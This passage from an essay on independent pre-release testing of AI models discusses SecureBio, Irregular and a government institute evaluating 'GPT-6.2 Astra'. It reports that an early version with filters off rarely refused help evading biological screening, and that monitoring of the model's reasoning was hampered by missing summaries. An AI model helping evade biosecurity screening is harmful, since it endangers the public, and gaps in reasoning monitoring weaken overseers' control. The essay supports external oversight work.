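Outside evaluators can catch what a developer misses if they have access in time. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an example from biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit, received the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. One early version, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all, and released the model on 17 November. Versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout,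 so the weakness SecureBio found was in one layer of protection.

But the developer decides who gets access, to what and for how long. Private evaluators may also depend on developers for their income. Irregular, for instance, sells evaluations and worked with OpenAI on its tests of Astra. This doesn't make Irregular's results wrong, and it produced the result that fits least well with OpenAI's rating.

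A government institute has less commercial interest in the result than a developer does, and it can run the same test on several companies' models, as AISI intends to do with Zero Energy. It can also draw on public agencies that deal with real attacks. Government involvement also has a democratic justification, because how much risk the public should bear is not a technical question. Murray and colleagues hope that estimates like theirs will help regulators set limits in terms of expected harm.

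Governments have practical weaknesses, however. AISI's incident in July showed that a public body can also lose control of a dangerous test. AISI also depends on developers' cooperation. When it examined how easily Astra's reasoning could be monitored, it had too little time to finish testing the model as an agent, according to OpenAI's system card. Up to 80% of the reasoning summaries it needed were missing on long simulated attacks.

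Independent checks before release are most needed when a developer concludes that its model is below a threshold or that its safeguards are sufficient, because those conclusions are also the profitable ones. A developer that announces its model may be dangerous usually accepts delay and extra cost, so others have less reason to doubt the finding and little to gain from making the developer wait for confirmation.
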